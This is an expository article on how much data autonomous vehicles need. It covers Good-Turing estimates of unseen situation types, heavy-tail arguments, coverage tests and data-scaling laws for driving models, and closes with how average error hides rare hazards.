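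*M*(*n*) is an average over all the logs that a fleet might have collected. If observations are independent, the actual missing mass seldom exceeds this average by much. After 10,000 observations, the chance of exceeding it by two percentage points is below 2%, according to a bound that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses for a different purpose.

### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

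The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, put the same problem in terms of miles. He imagined a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and a developer who tests it for a billion miles and fixes whatever turns up. The result depends on how many kinds of surprise there are:

| | If there are 100 kinds | If there are 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
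| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises met in a billion miles, before fixes | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds met at least once | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing every kind met | very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes make surprises 1% less frequent. Testing and fixing until the vehicle averages ten million miles between surprises would take about 230 billion miles.

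Surprises occur at the same rate in both columns when testing starts, so a developer cannot tell from the rate which column applies, but can tell from how often each kind of surprise repeats. In a log of about a thousand surprises, each kind would appear about ten times if there were 100 kinds, whereas about 990 of the surprises would be the only one of their kind if there were 100,000.

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix works and cures only the kind of surprise that prompted it. Either assumption could be wrong for a learned model. Retraining sometimes fails to cure the fault, and training on a ladder in the lane may also help the model with a plank. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of a position paper on the subject, allows that engineers can generalise from recorded events to whole classes of unusual situations. Koopman concluded that a heavy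 tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing alone. A vehicle would also have to detect that it is in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe.

### The shape of the real tail

Nobody has established the value of *a* for driving situations, or even that a power law describes them. Koopman's slide on the real-world distribution has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he still writes that the tail *might* be too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events. He states more definitely that the industry has given up on catching them all, after spending tens of billions of dollars.

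The evidence on how widely road users' behaviour varies is better. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one formula, a power law with an offset, fits the behaviour of both human drivers and automated vehicles, including in rare safety-critical events. Simulations based on it produced crash rates per million vehicle miles consistent with real ones. This supports the idea that extreme behaviour is more common than a bell curve would suggest. But a team can't use the formula's exponent for *a*, because the formula describes variation in how vehicles move, whereas *a* describes how the frequencies of different kinds of situation compare.

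A team can check its own log for a power law in two ways. Under a power law with exponent *a*, the number of situation types found grows as *n*^(1/*a*), where *n* is the amount of data, so ten times as much data yields about 3.2 times as many types if *a* = 2 and 4.6 times as many if *a* = 1.5. The share of those types that appear only once in the log settles near 1/*a*, which is half for *a* = 2 and two-thirds for *a* = 1.5. If both checks give the same exponent, that is reasonable evidence of a power law over the range of frequencies in the log, but much weaker evidence about situations a thousand times rarer, which could depart from the power law in either direction.

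### The Good-Turing estimate

A team can also estimate the missing mass without assuming any shape for the tail. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) recounts that Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on the problem in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Good published the method in 1953.

The method uses *f*₁, the number of types that appear exactly once in the log. For type *i* to appear exactly once in *n* observations, one observation has to be of that type and the other *n* − 1 have to miss it. The single appearance can come at any of *n* places, so the probability is *n* × *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1). Adding this up over all types gives the expected value of *f*₁, and dividing by *n* gives

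*E*[*f*₁] ÷ *n* = Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)^(*n*−1) = *M*(*n* − 1)

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 observations, which is nearly the same as after *n* when the log is large. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore *f*₁ ÷ *n*. If 300 types occur exactly once in a log of 10,000 events, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%. About 30 of the next thousand events should belong to types that are not in the log.

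*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of events, and that its expected squared error is about 0.61/*n* in the worst case. For 10,000 events, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points. If the estimate is 3%, the true value could easily be 2.5% or 3.5% but is unlikely to be 6%.

A missing mass of 3% might consist of about 300 types with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, or about 30,000 types with a probability of one in a million each. In either case, about 300 types would occur exactly once in the log. Another 10,000 events would reduce the missing mass to about 1.1% if there are 300 missing types, but would barely change it if there are 30,000.

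The number of types that occur exactly twice, *f*₂, helps to tell these apart. It would be about 150 if the rare types have a probability of 1 in 10,000, but only one or two if they have a probability of one in a million. A lower bound that the statistician Chao published in 1984 turns the counts into an estimate of how many types are missing:

Missing types ≥ *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

With *f*₁ = 300, the bound is 300 when *f*₂ = 150, 22,500 when *f*₂ = 2, and 45,000 when *f*₂ = 1, so it is very unstable when *f*₂ is small. Still, a log in which almost no rare situation appears twice is a clear sign that drive-and-fix testing will progress slowly.

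One example is seldom enough for a model to learn from, so a team may care about types with few examples as well as types with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing estimation for machine learning systems by setting a minimum amount of data that each operating state needs. It applies the method to edge sensing, where small devices interpret their own sensor data, but the idea also applies to driving. The probability that the next event is of a type with fewer than *k* examples is roughly the share of the log that belongs to types with *k* examples or fewer, by the same reasoning that gives *f*₁ ÷ *n*. Suppose that in a log of 10,000 events, 300 types occur once, 150 twice and 50 three times, and the team wants at least three examples of each type. Then about (300 + 300 + 150) ÷ 10,000 = 7.5% of coming events will be of types with too few examples, including the 3% that are entirely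 new.

### When the Good-Turing estimate misleads

Like a coverage score, the estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the types. If "driving" is the only type, the estimated missing mass is 0%, and if every exact place and time makes a new type, it is 100%. A sensible rule is to treat two events as the same type if they call for the same behaviour from the vehicle, but this can be hard to apply. Koopman's essay compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The vehicle can go after stopping at the fixed sign, but it has to wait for the road worker to turn the sign to "slow". If engineers label both scenes "person beside stop sign", they won't count the road worker as a new type.

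Labelling errors also affect the count. If a tagging model wrongly gives 100 ordinary events a hundred different rare labels that occur nowhere else, the estimate for a log of 10,000 events rises by one percentage point. *NOVA* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to scientific discovery by AI, notes that the estimate includes the chance of a new invalid proposal, so it gives only an upper bound on the chance of a new valid one. Driving logs can contain invalid novelties too, such as a smear on a lens that the software reports as an unknown object. Errors can also lower the estimate, if the model files something new under a familiar label.

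Fleet data also violate the assumption of independence. If ten vehicles pass the same overturned trailer and each logs it, the trailer counts as a type with ten observations, although the fleet met it only once. If a log of 10,000 events consists of 1,000 encounters with ten records each, *f*₁ is zero and the estimated missing mass is 0%. Counting by encounter might show 30 types that occurred once among 1,000, which is 3% again. Teams should therefore merge records of the same encounter before they count. They also need to decide how long roadworks at one junction remain the same encounter, which has no obviously right answer.

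The estimate predicts the next event only if that event comes from the same mixture of places, seasons and traffic as the log. A log from April to September can give a missing mass of 0.1% for another summer day and be useless for an icy morning. Roads also change as new kinds of vehicle and new road layouts appear. If event types that did not exist last year make up 0.1% of this year's events, collecting more of last year's data cannot bring the missing mass below 0.1%. For a Level 5 vehicle, the relevant mixture is all the driving in its region, and no test fleet samples that at random.

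Even a correct estimate does not measure harm, because it weights situations only by how often they occur. Koopman compares rare crashes to lottery prizes. Each Powerball ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize, so a sample of a million tickets has about a 1 in 292 chance of including a winner. The sample would show almost everything that is likely to happen to the next buyer, but it would very probably not include a grand prize, which is the most important outcome.

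A team could try to correct for this by giving each type a severity score, adding up the scores of the types that occur once, and dividing by *n*. On average this gives the expected harm from missing types, but when a few severe types account for most of the harm, the result depends mainly on whether the fleet happened to encounter one of them. If 299 of the 300 types have a score of 1 and the last has a score of 1,000, the result is 0.13 with that event in the log and 0.03 without it.

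### How much ordinary driving is enough

Another group of methods measures saturation, the point at which adding data no longer changes the results. Researchers record how people drive, fit a probability curve to the measurements, and check how much the curve changes or how uncertain it remains as they add data.

Wang, Liu and Zhao (2017), in *How Much Data is Enough?*, did this for car-following, in which a driver stays behind another car in the same lane. Their data came from a large naturalistic driving project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which people drove as they normally would in cars fitted with recording equipment. They extracted 67,754 car-following events by 46 drivers, each longer than 30 seconds, and left out slow traffic and any period in which a car cut in or changed lanes. The four variables they used were the driver's speed and acceleration, the distance to the car ahead, and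 the difference in speed.

For each variable they estimated a density *f̂*, a smooth curve that shows how often each value occurs. Then they added another 2,000 measurements, equivalent to 200 seconds of driving, and compared the new curve with the old one using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = ∫ *f̂*(*x*; *n* + 2,000) × ln[*f̂*(*x*; *n* + 2,000) ÷ *f̂*(*x*; *n*)] d*x*

The divergence is 0 if the curves are identical and grows as they differ. Wang and colleagues considered the data sufficient when the divergence changed by no more than 0.0001 from one step to the next, and used the time for whichever of the four variables took longest to reach that point. The median was about 225 minutes per driver. When they analyzed all four variables together for 21 drivers, the median was 195 minutes.

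By this criterion, under four hours of car-following data is enough to describe how one person normally follows a car. But rare behaviour barely affects the criterion. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre makes up a millionth of a person's driving, and the existing curve underestimates that probability by a factor of a million. Correcting the curve would add about 0.000001 × ln(1,000,000) = 0.000014 to the divergence, far below the threshold. Wang and colleagues state that they did not investigate low-probability events such as accidents. In the published work they reviewed, studies that modelled driver behaviour used 288 minutes of data on average, whereas studies of accidents used about three years.

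De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, estimated the error of the fitted curve instead of its latest change. This is better in principle, because a curve can stop changing before it is right. Their measure is the mean integrated squared error, the expected total squared difference between the true density *f* and the estimate *f̂*. Since nobody knows the true density, they used an approximation that needs only the estimate:

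*J*(*n*) = (*h*⁴ ÷ 4) × ∫ (∇²*f̂*)² d*x* + *μ* ÷ (*n* × *h*^*d*)

Here *h* is the amount of smoothing, *d* is the number of parameters that describe each event, *μ* is a constant, and ∇²*f̂* measures how sharply the curve bends. The first part of the formula is the error from smoothing away real peaks and dips. The second is the random error from having only *n* events, and it grows quickly with *d* when *h* is small. De Gelder and colleagues first tried the formula on artificial data with a known density. Its estimate followed the true error as the data grew but was always somewhat too high, so relying on it would lead to collecting too much data rather than too little.

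They then applied it to 60 hours of driving by 20 people, which contained about 2,800 occasions when a driver braked without coming to a full stop. They described each occasion by its average deceleration, loss of speed and final speed. For an error of 0.003, about 800 occasions were enough if they assumed that deceleration was independent of the other two measures. Without that assumption, they needed about 28,000, ten times as many as they had.

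From experience with these data, they suggest an error of 0.01 for analysing normal driving and about 0.001 for analysing edge cases as well. Their fitted trends, 0.017 × *n*^(−0.26) with the independence assumption and 0.019 × *n*^(−0.18) without it, show how costly the stricter target is:

| Treatment of deceleration | Braking events for an error of 0.003 | Braking events for an error of 0.001 | Driving time for an error of 0.001, at the same rate of braking |
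|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the other two numbers | about 800 | about 54,000 | about 1,160 hours |
| Dependent on them | about 28,000 | about 12.7 million | about 31 years without a break |

The figures for 0.001 extrapolate far beyond 2,800 events and are reliable only as orders of magnitude. All of them cover a single activity, described by three numbers, and exclude full stops.

De Gelder and colleagues distinguish the completeness of such activities from the completeness of whole scenarios, and from whether any class of scenario is missing. They compare missing classes to the unseen species that biologists try to count using methods such as Good-Turing estimation, but leave this problem for future work. De Gelder's dissertation (2022), *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, uses the same measure of completeness and also generates tests by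 drawing values from fitted densities. If a density is too low in its tail, the generator will produce too few extreme tests, and a developer may conclude from this that extremes are rare.

### Collecting every type of scenario

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, asked when a team can stop looking for new scenario types. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, named after people who collect a set of cards or stickers that come in random packets. With *N* equally likely stickers, the expected number that a collector must buy is *N* × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*). For 45 stickers that is about 198, and the last one alone takes 45 on average. If the stickers have unequal probabilities *pᵢ*, the expected number is

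*E*(*X*) = ∫ [1 − Π (1 − *e*^(−*pᵢx*))] d*x* (from 0 to infinity)

The average number of samples needed to complete the set depends largely on the rarest sticker. A team also needs to know the number of samples *S* that completes the set with a chosen probability, such as 99%, which Hauer and colleagues found by simulating the collection many times.

A driving team does not know how many types of situation exist, so one method adds a hypothetical undiscovered type with probability *p*_new and scales down the probabilities of the known types to make room for it. If the team has collected more than a threshold of *S* samples without finding such a type, it can conclude with the chosen confidence that no type that common is missing. In one example, a motorway dataset has 50,000 samples covering 45 types. For *p*_new = 0.0001 and 99% confidence, *S* is 46,561, so the dataset is large enough to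 support that conclusion. For *p*_new = 0.00001, *S* is 512,982, so the team needs more samples to reach the same confidence.

The number of types already on the list hardly affected the result. With *p*_new = 0.001 and 95% confidence, a list of 15 types needed 2,991 samples and a list of 45 needed 3,001. When the hypothetical type is much the rarest, a simple formula is enough:

*S* ≈ ln[1 ÷ (1 − confidence)] ÷ *p*_new

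For 99% confidence, the formula gives about 46,050 samples at *p*_new = 0.0001 and 460,500 at 0.00001. The simulated figure for 0.00001 is about 11% higher than the formula's, for no evident reason, but 50,000 samples are far fewer than either estimate for that value.

A scenario type with a probability of 0.0001 isn't very rare. If a scenario lasts ten seconds on average, 10,000 scenarios take about 28 hours, so the list in the example is complete only for types that a vehicle meets about once every 28 hours of driving or more often. To meet one of Koopman's 100-million-mile surprises with 99% confidence, a fleet would need to drive about 460 million miles.

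The 99% also applies to only one hypothetical type. If 100 undiscovered types each had a probability of 0.0001, the chance that 46,561 samples would include all of them is below 40%. Thousands of rarer types could also be missing, and their combined probability could be substantial. A team can get a stronger result by finalizing its list of known types before collecting fresh samples. If 50,000 independent samples then contain no type that isn't on the list, the combined probability of all missing types is below about 0.009%, with 99% confidence, however many there are.

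Three of the four distributions in the study were fictional, and the fourth came from an earlier study with only six types. That earlier study defined the six types by hand and assigned every recording to one of them, so, as Hauer and colleagues point out, it could not have discovered a seventh. Any team whose software has no "none of these" category has the same problem, and its list of types will look complete from the first day. Hauer and colleagues also warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. They add that suitable values for *p*_new are difficult to choose in advance and that real samples may not be independent.

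### Why common behaviour settles before rare hazards

Estimates of common behaviour settle quickly, partly because common behaviour makes up most of the data. In an hour of motorway traffic, a driver might follow other cars for 50 minutes and never brake hard. Any summary that weights behaviour by frequency will therefore be nearly final before the log contains enough hard braking to analyse.

Some rare hazards also differ in kind from common behaviour. Very hard braking lies on the same scale as gentle braking, so a well-fitted curve gives some idea of how often it happens. A mattress sliding off a van roof isn't on any scale of braking or following distance, so ten thousand more hours of car-following data would refine those curves but give no estimate of how often mattresses fall.

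Rare situations can also be new combinations of familiar things, like the road worker with the stop sign. The log may have so many pedestrians, poles and stop signs that another thousand of each would add nothing, yet it may still lack that combination.

The German research project AVEAS records traffic where hazards are more likely to occur. *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek et al., 2024) describes how the project searches accident databases and police records for places with many accidents of a relevant type, then collects data there. Actual accidents are too rare even at these places, so the project aims to capture near misses, which the paper defines as situations in which chance, more than anything the road users did, prevented an accident. If the researchers randomly vary the details of a near miss in simulation, the share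 of runs that end in a crash should approximate real accident statistics, so they can use this comparison to check their models.

Recording at dangerous places yields more hazards per hour, but an estimate of the missing mass (the probability that the next situation is of a type not yet recorded) based on those recordings applies only to those places. A team that collects data this way still needs a separate log of unselected driving to estimate how often its vehicles will meet something new.

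## How driving models improve with more training data

A team can use a log of situations to estimate how often its vehicles still meet something new, but the log doesn't show how much a driving model learns from the recordings. To measure that, researchers train the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets and test its error on recordings kept out of training. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results and use it to predict how far the error would fall with more data.

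In these experiments, more training data brings the models' predictions steadily closer to what human drivers did, though each gain requires more data than the last. Whether the models also drive better is much less certain, particularly in rare situations.

### A power law with a floor

The usual formula is

error = floor + *b* × *x*^*c*

Here *x* is the amount of training data, for example in hours. The exponent *c* is negative, so the second term shrinks as *x* grows, and it shrinks faster when *c* is more negative. The factor *b* scales that term. The floor is the error the same model would still have with unlimited data of the same kind.

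Doubling the data multiplies the second term by 2^*c*. If *c* is −0.4, each doubling removes about 24% of the error above the floor. Going from 10 hours to 20 removes the same share as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but the second step takes a thousand times as many new hours.

The fitted floor is a single number that doesn't separate its causes. Some of it comes from variation in driving itself, since two careful drivers will take the same bend at slightly different speeds and no model can match both. The rest comes from the model and its sensors, because a small network can't represent everything in the data and a forward camera can't see a car alongside.

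The long tail may be one reason for a curve of this shape. If a model made a large error on types of situation missing from its training data and a small, constant error on all the others, its average error would be a constant plus a term proportional to the missing mass. The missing mass falls as a power of the amount of data when the frequencies of the types follow a power law. But real models learn gradually and generalise between types, so a team can't work out the shape of the tail from *c*.

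### From 16 hours to 8,192

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment at NVIDIA in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They built ten training sets from recordings in more than ten countries, each twice the size of the last, from 16 to 8,192 hours. The training and test recordings came from separate areas, and the mix of roads, lighting and weather stayed about the same at every size.

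The model receives one image from a front camera, the vehicle's current motion, and an instruction such as a turn in a certain number of metres. It outputs a path for the next three seconds. The main measure was the final displacement error, the distance between the predicted position after three seconds and the human driver's actual position. After training on 8,192 hours of data, the average error was 0.912 metres.

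Naumann and colleagues scaled the errors so that the largest equals 1 and fitted

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × *x*^(−0.396)

At 8,192 hours the second term is 0.038 and the total error is 0.581, so the floor is only about 6.6% lower. More data can reduce only the second term. To cut the total error by 1%, or 0.0058, the second term must shrink to 85% of its size, which takes 1.52 times as much data, or about 4,200 more hours. For a 5% cut it must shrink to 24% of its size, which takes about 36 times as much data.

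| Reduction in error | In distance | Additional hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 cm | about 4,000 |
| 3% | 2.7 cm | about 29,000 |
| 5% | 4.6 cm | about 273,000 |
| 6% | 5.5 cm | about 3.6 million |
| 10% | 9.1 cm | no amount is enough |

The first three figures for hours are the study's own, and the last two follow from the fitted values. (Rounding explains why 4,200 differs slightly from the published 4,000.)

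### Why the floor is no limit of driving

The 10% row applies to one small network with one camera. When Naumann and colleagues replaced the network's image-processing part, which had 11.2 million parameters, with a version that had 24.3 million, it reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours of data. A team relying on the first curve might have spent years collecting data when it could have used a larger network instead.

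Using three cameras instead of one hardly changed the overall error, but in a comparison at 512 hours, the errors on lane changes and turns were 4–5% lower. These gains had little effect on the overall error because nearly 92% of the data was lane keeping.

The extrapolations were also too optimistic. As a test, Naumann and colleagues fitted curves to the results up to 2,048 hours and used them to predict how much data the model would need to reach the errors it later achieved with 8,192:

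| Type of driving | Error at 8,192 hours | Hours the curve predicted for that error | Hours the larger network needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 m | 4,793 | about 3,000 |
| Lane keeping | 0.880 m | 4,931 | 2,970 |
| Lane changes | 1.543 m | 10,000 | 1,815 |
| Turns | 1.731 m | 2,789 | 2,597 |

The prediction for turns was too low by a factor of almost three, even though it extrapolated only four times beyond the data behind it. The 273,000-hour estimate extrapolates more than thirty times beyond the data, so it is best read as a rough indication that the amount is enormous.

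The error also fell at different rates for the three kinds of driving. Between the smallest and largest training sets, it fell by about 42% for lane keeping but only about 32% for lane changes. The error curve for turns needed a different formula and was starting to flatten at 8,192 hours. Lane changes made up 3% of the data, so the largest set contained about 250 hours of them.

A team can use such differences to decide which data to add. *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides a dataset into domains, fits a scaling law to each, and keeps adding data from whichever domain has the largest predicted gain. The method scored higher than several other selection methods on a combined measure of obeying driving rules, with up to 80% less data.

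### How large the model should be

NVIDIA's larger network gained more from the same recordings, so the amount of data a team needs depends on the size of its model. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied model size and data together at Waymo, using about 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their models take the output of a separate perception system, not camera images. From information such as the positions of road users and the state of traffic lights over the past five seconds, they predict how eight road users will move during the next eleven seconds.

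Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, on seven fixed budgets of computation. On a fixed budget, a larger model gets through fewer training examples. A model that is too small can't make full use of its examples, and one that is too large gets too few, so the lowest error lies somewhere in between. As the computation *C* increased, the best combination grew as follows:

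number of parameters ∝ *C*^0.63

number of training examples ∝ *C*^0.44

With ten times the computation, the best model has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The exponent behind the parameter figure has a margin of ±0.08, so the 4.3 could be between about 3.5 and 5.1. The increase in examples doesn't imply an equal increase in hours of driving, because the examples overlap (a new one starts every 1.5 seconds of driving) and a model can train on the same one more than once.

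The best driving model for a given amount of computation was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and was trained on far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because so much driving is uneventful. If most examples show a car going straight, a model needs a great many examples to learn the less common manoeuvres.

Waymo's error curve also fitted the results better when it included a floor, a level below which the error does not fall. Baniodeh and colleagues don't know whether that floor reflects how unpredictable traffic is. They mainly suspect that it comes from the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the basic information the models received from the perception system.

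The researchers also looked for cheaper training data. A test vehicle records the drivers around it as well as its own driving, so they trained some models only on the other road users' driving and tested how well these models predicted the test vehicle's path. Training on ten miles of observed driving was as effective as training on two to three miles of the test vehicle's own driving. All the observed drivers were near a Waymo vehicle, so this ratio may be different for recordings from elsewhere.

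### Better predictions and better driving

The errors described so far come from open-loop evaluation, in which a model predicts a path from a recording and researchers compare it with the path the human driver took. The model's prediction doesn't change what happens next in the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next.

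This difference matters because small errors can build up. If the model drifts 20 cm to the left, it has few recorded examples of how to recover from there, so the car may drift further until it leaves the road. Researchers call this mismatch between the recorded situations and those the model's own driving leads to "covariate shift".

Naumann and colleagues tested their models in NVIDIA's simulator on two motorway scenarios with little other traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance the vehicle drove before leaving the drivable area increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 km, which is far too short for practical use. Enlarging the planning part of the network didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's. Yet the open-loop error, which measures how far the model's predictions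 are from recorded driving, kept falling up to 8,192 hours.

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested Waymo's models in closed loop. They briefly trained each one further to follow a route, then had it drive in simulated scenarios for 30 seconds at a time. The number of failed scenarios fell as the computation used in training increased, along a curve much like the one for prediction error. They caution that the range of computation they tested is too narrow to establish a power law.

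| | NVIDIA | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the model | Camera images | Positions of road users, road layout and traffic lights |
| What increased | Hours of training data | Computation, with model size and data growing together |
| Simulated task | Staying on a motorway with little traffic | 30-second scenarios chosen for interest and variety |
| What counted as failure | Leaving the drivable area | A collision caused by the model, or much more or much less progress than the human driver |
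| Result | No gain after 256 hours | Fewer failures with more computation |

Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies that found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results compared models of different designs, so something other than scale could have caused the mismatch. Differences in design don't explain NVIDIA's plateau, because Naumann and colleagues saw it when they changed only the amount of data.

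The way each model chose its path may explain part of the difference. NVIDIA's model produced a single path. Waymo's generated 128 possible paths at every step and picked one close to the others, with some preference for making progress. This probably filtered out many odd predictions. NVIDIA's model was also tested on simulated images after training on real ones, whereas Waymo's received no images.

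The definitions of failure also differ. Waymo counts leaving the road as a failure only if it leads to a collision or affects progress. Short runs could also hide some failures. At the average speed in Waymo's dataset, about 20 km/h, a vehicle covers roughly 170 metres in 30 seconds. If it left the road at random, once per kilometre on average, it would still complete about 85% of such runs without doing so.

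The two studies show that closed-loop driving can improve with scale, but that a falling open-loop error doesn't guarantee it. An older experiment by the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had already found a gap between open-loop error and closed-loop performance. *Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) used up to 4 million short driving demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. The open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188 and no floor, so halving it would take about 40 times as much data.

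In the earlier version of the paper, nearly all scores across 100 closed-loop scenarios rose quickly up to about 2 million demonstrations and more slowly after that. In the revised version, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), navigation and efficiency kept improving steadily, but gains in safety and comfort were already slowing between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Both versions note that the open-loop and closed-loop test conditions didn't fully match, and neither shows safety improving as fast as open-loop error fell.

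### Adding rare scenarios on purpose

Because adding more data with the same mixture of scenarios improved safety less and less, Zheng and colleagues tried changing the mixture. They sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 types of scenario and picked two on which the model did badly. Judging by the labels, one involves changing lanes to reach a side road and the other involves joining a main road from a side road. They added examples of each of these two types while keeping the dataset the same size.

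| Scenario | Examples in training | Average open-loop error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 |
| Side road to main road | 643 | 0.786 |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 |

About 17,000 extra examples of the first scenario cut its error by a third. If this scenario followed the power law for the whole dataset, the same improvement would take about eight times as much data in the usual mixture, or nearly 15 million more demonstrations. Targeting a scenario therefore takes far less data, provided that the team already knows which scenario is weak and can find examples of it. The extra examples replaced others because the size of the dataset stayed constant, so the team also has to check that the model hasn't become worse at something else.

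Zheng and colleagues then removed two types of scenario from training: steering around an obstacle on a motorway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations of the other 21 types, the model did clearly worse on the missing two than on similar scenarios. With 2 million, the gap nearly closed, and the model did better on the motorway obstacles than on some types it had trained on. They argue that the model combined what it had learned about driving fast and about passing obstacles slowly.

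This result is encouraging for Level 5 because nobody can record every combination of conditions. But both missing scenarios combined familiar elements, and the tests were open-loop. The result is much weaker evidence about how a model would handle an unfamiliar obstacle, such as a mattress sliding off a van.

### What the model predicts before a crash

A model that drives well in most scenes may have learned to predict what other drivers will do, or it may have learned simple habits that usually work. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by looking inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from a network's internal values where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. If the probe predicts more accurately from those values than from the network's raw input, the network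 has computed something useful about that vehicle's future.

The study tested models trained by imitation and by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The imitation model's closed-loop results began to flatten after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or 50 hours of traffic. The probe's advantage stopped growing at about 10,000 scenes. With more data, the model got better at ignoring distant vehicles, but it still didn't clearly single out the nearby ones that were approaching.

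The signal for the other vehicle became strong only in the last second before a collision. That is too late to stop at city speeds, since a car braking hard from 50 km/h, at 8 metres per second squared, is still doing about 21 km/h after one second. The reinforcement learning model collided much less often, but its few collisions showed the same pattern.

When Jeon and colleagues removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should make driving easier, the models left the road more often and made less progress. This suggests that the models had partly learned to use surrounding traffic as a guide to where the road goes. Larger training sets reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

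The researchers also changed the models' internal values, either to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle or to place that vehicle in the model's path. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement learning model, often for the better. Better predictions can therefore lead to better plans, although only a handful of these cases tested whether correcting a mistake helped. The probe was also coarse, with squares 12.5 metres wide, and may have missed information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

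### Changing what the model learns from

The plateaus might come from the way these models are trained. If so, more recordings of the same kind would help little. Newer work tries to get more out of each recording or to let the model practise.

Developers build vision-language-action models by taking large networks already trained on images and text and training them to drive. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue that driving paths alone give such large networks too little to learn from. A three-second path of six points is twelve numbers, whereas one camera image contains hundreds of thousands. They therefore also trained the model to predict camera images. On a dataset of 70 million frames, this extra task increased the benefit of adding data, and they report that training on more paths alone could not match the results.

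They also found that a complex method of generating paths often did better than a simpler one on small datasets, but the simpler one did better on the largest. A team that chooses its design in small experiments may therefore pick one that does worse with more data. The large-scale results come from only 100 test scenarios, though, so a single collision changes the collision rate by a percentage point.

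Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, address covariate shift by training the model in a simulator. They first use reinforcement learning to train a small "teacher" that has exact information about the positions of all road users. Then the "student", the model they want, drives every vehicle in the simulation using simple rendered images. Wherever the student ends up, the teacher supplies a good path to learn from. Finally, they adapt the image-processing part of the student to real camera images.

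In that simulator, a student that only imitated the teacher stopped improving after about 100 million steps, while one that practised kept improving. Practice also beat imitation in a more realistic simulator built from real recordings. Imitation scored 18.6 (higher is better), practice with one student vehicle at a time scored 30.1, and practice with the student driving all vehicles scored 33.2. The network was the same each time, so this is good evidence that a lack of recovery examples causes much of the closed-loop plateau.

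In the hardest scenarios, however, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the stronger practised model scored 21.6, below the 32.5 of the same network trained on human driving. Rowe and colleagues attribute this to the imitation model's faster driving, which let it get away from the other vehicles. When it crashed, its average speed was 5.3 metres per second, against 2.0 for the practised model. The explanation is plausible, but a vehicle that stops and gets stuck has also failed to handle the scenario.

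Practice also can't teach the model about things the simulator lacks. Rowe and colleagues' simulator represents vehicles and pedestrians as boxes and has no debris, unusual obstacles, weather or changes in lighting. Its scenes start from real recordings, so the variety of those recordings still limits the variety of the scenes. Generated data can add variety. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a method that turns ordinary single-camera videos of rare events, such as dashcam clips, into multi-camera training data, and reports that these data made a vision-language-action model more robust in closed-loop tests of rare situations.

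### Lower average error and rare situations

An average prediction error hides rare situations, just as an average crash rate does. Suppose a child runs into the road in one of every 100,000 test examples, and the model's path is wrong by 5 metres each time. Those errors add 0.05 mm to the average. In NVIDIA's study, a 1% improvement was about 9 mm, so a model could improve by 1% repeatedly without getting any better at avoiding the child.

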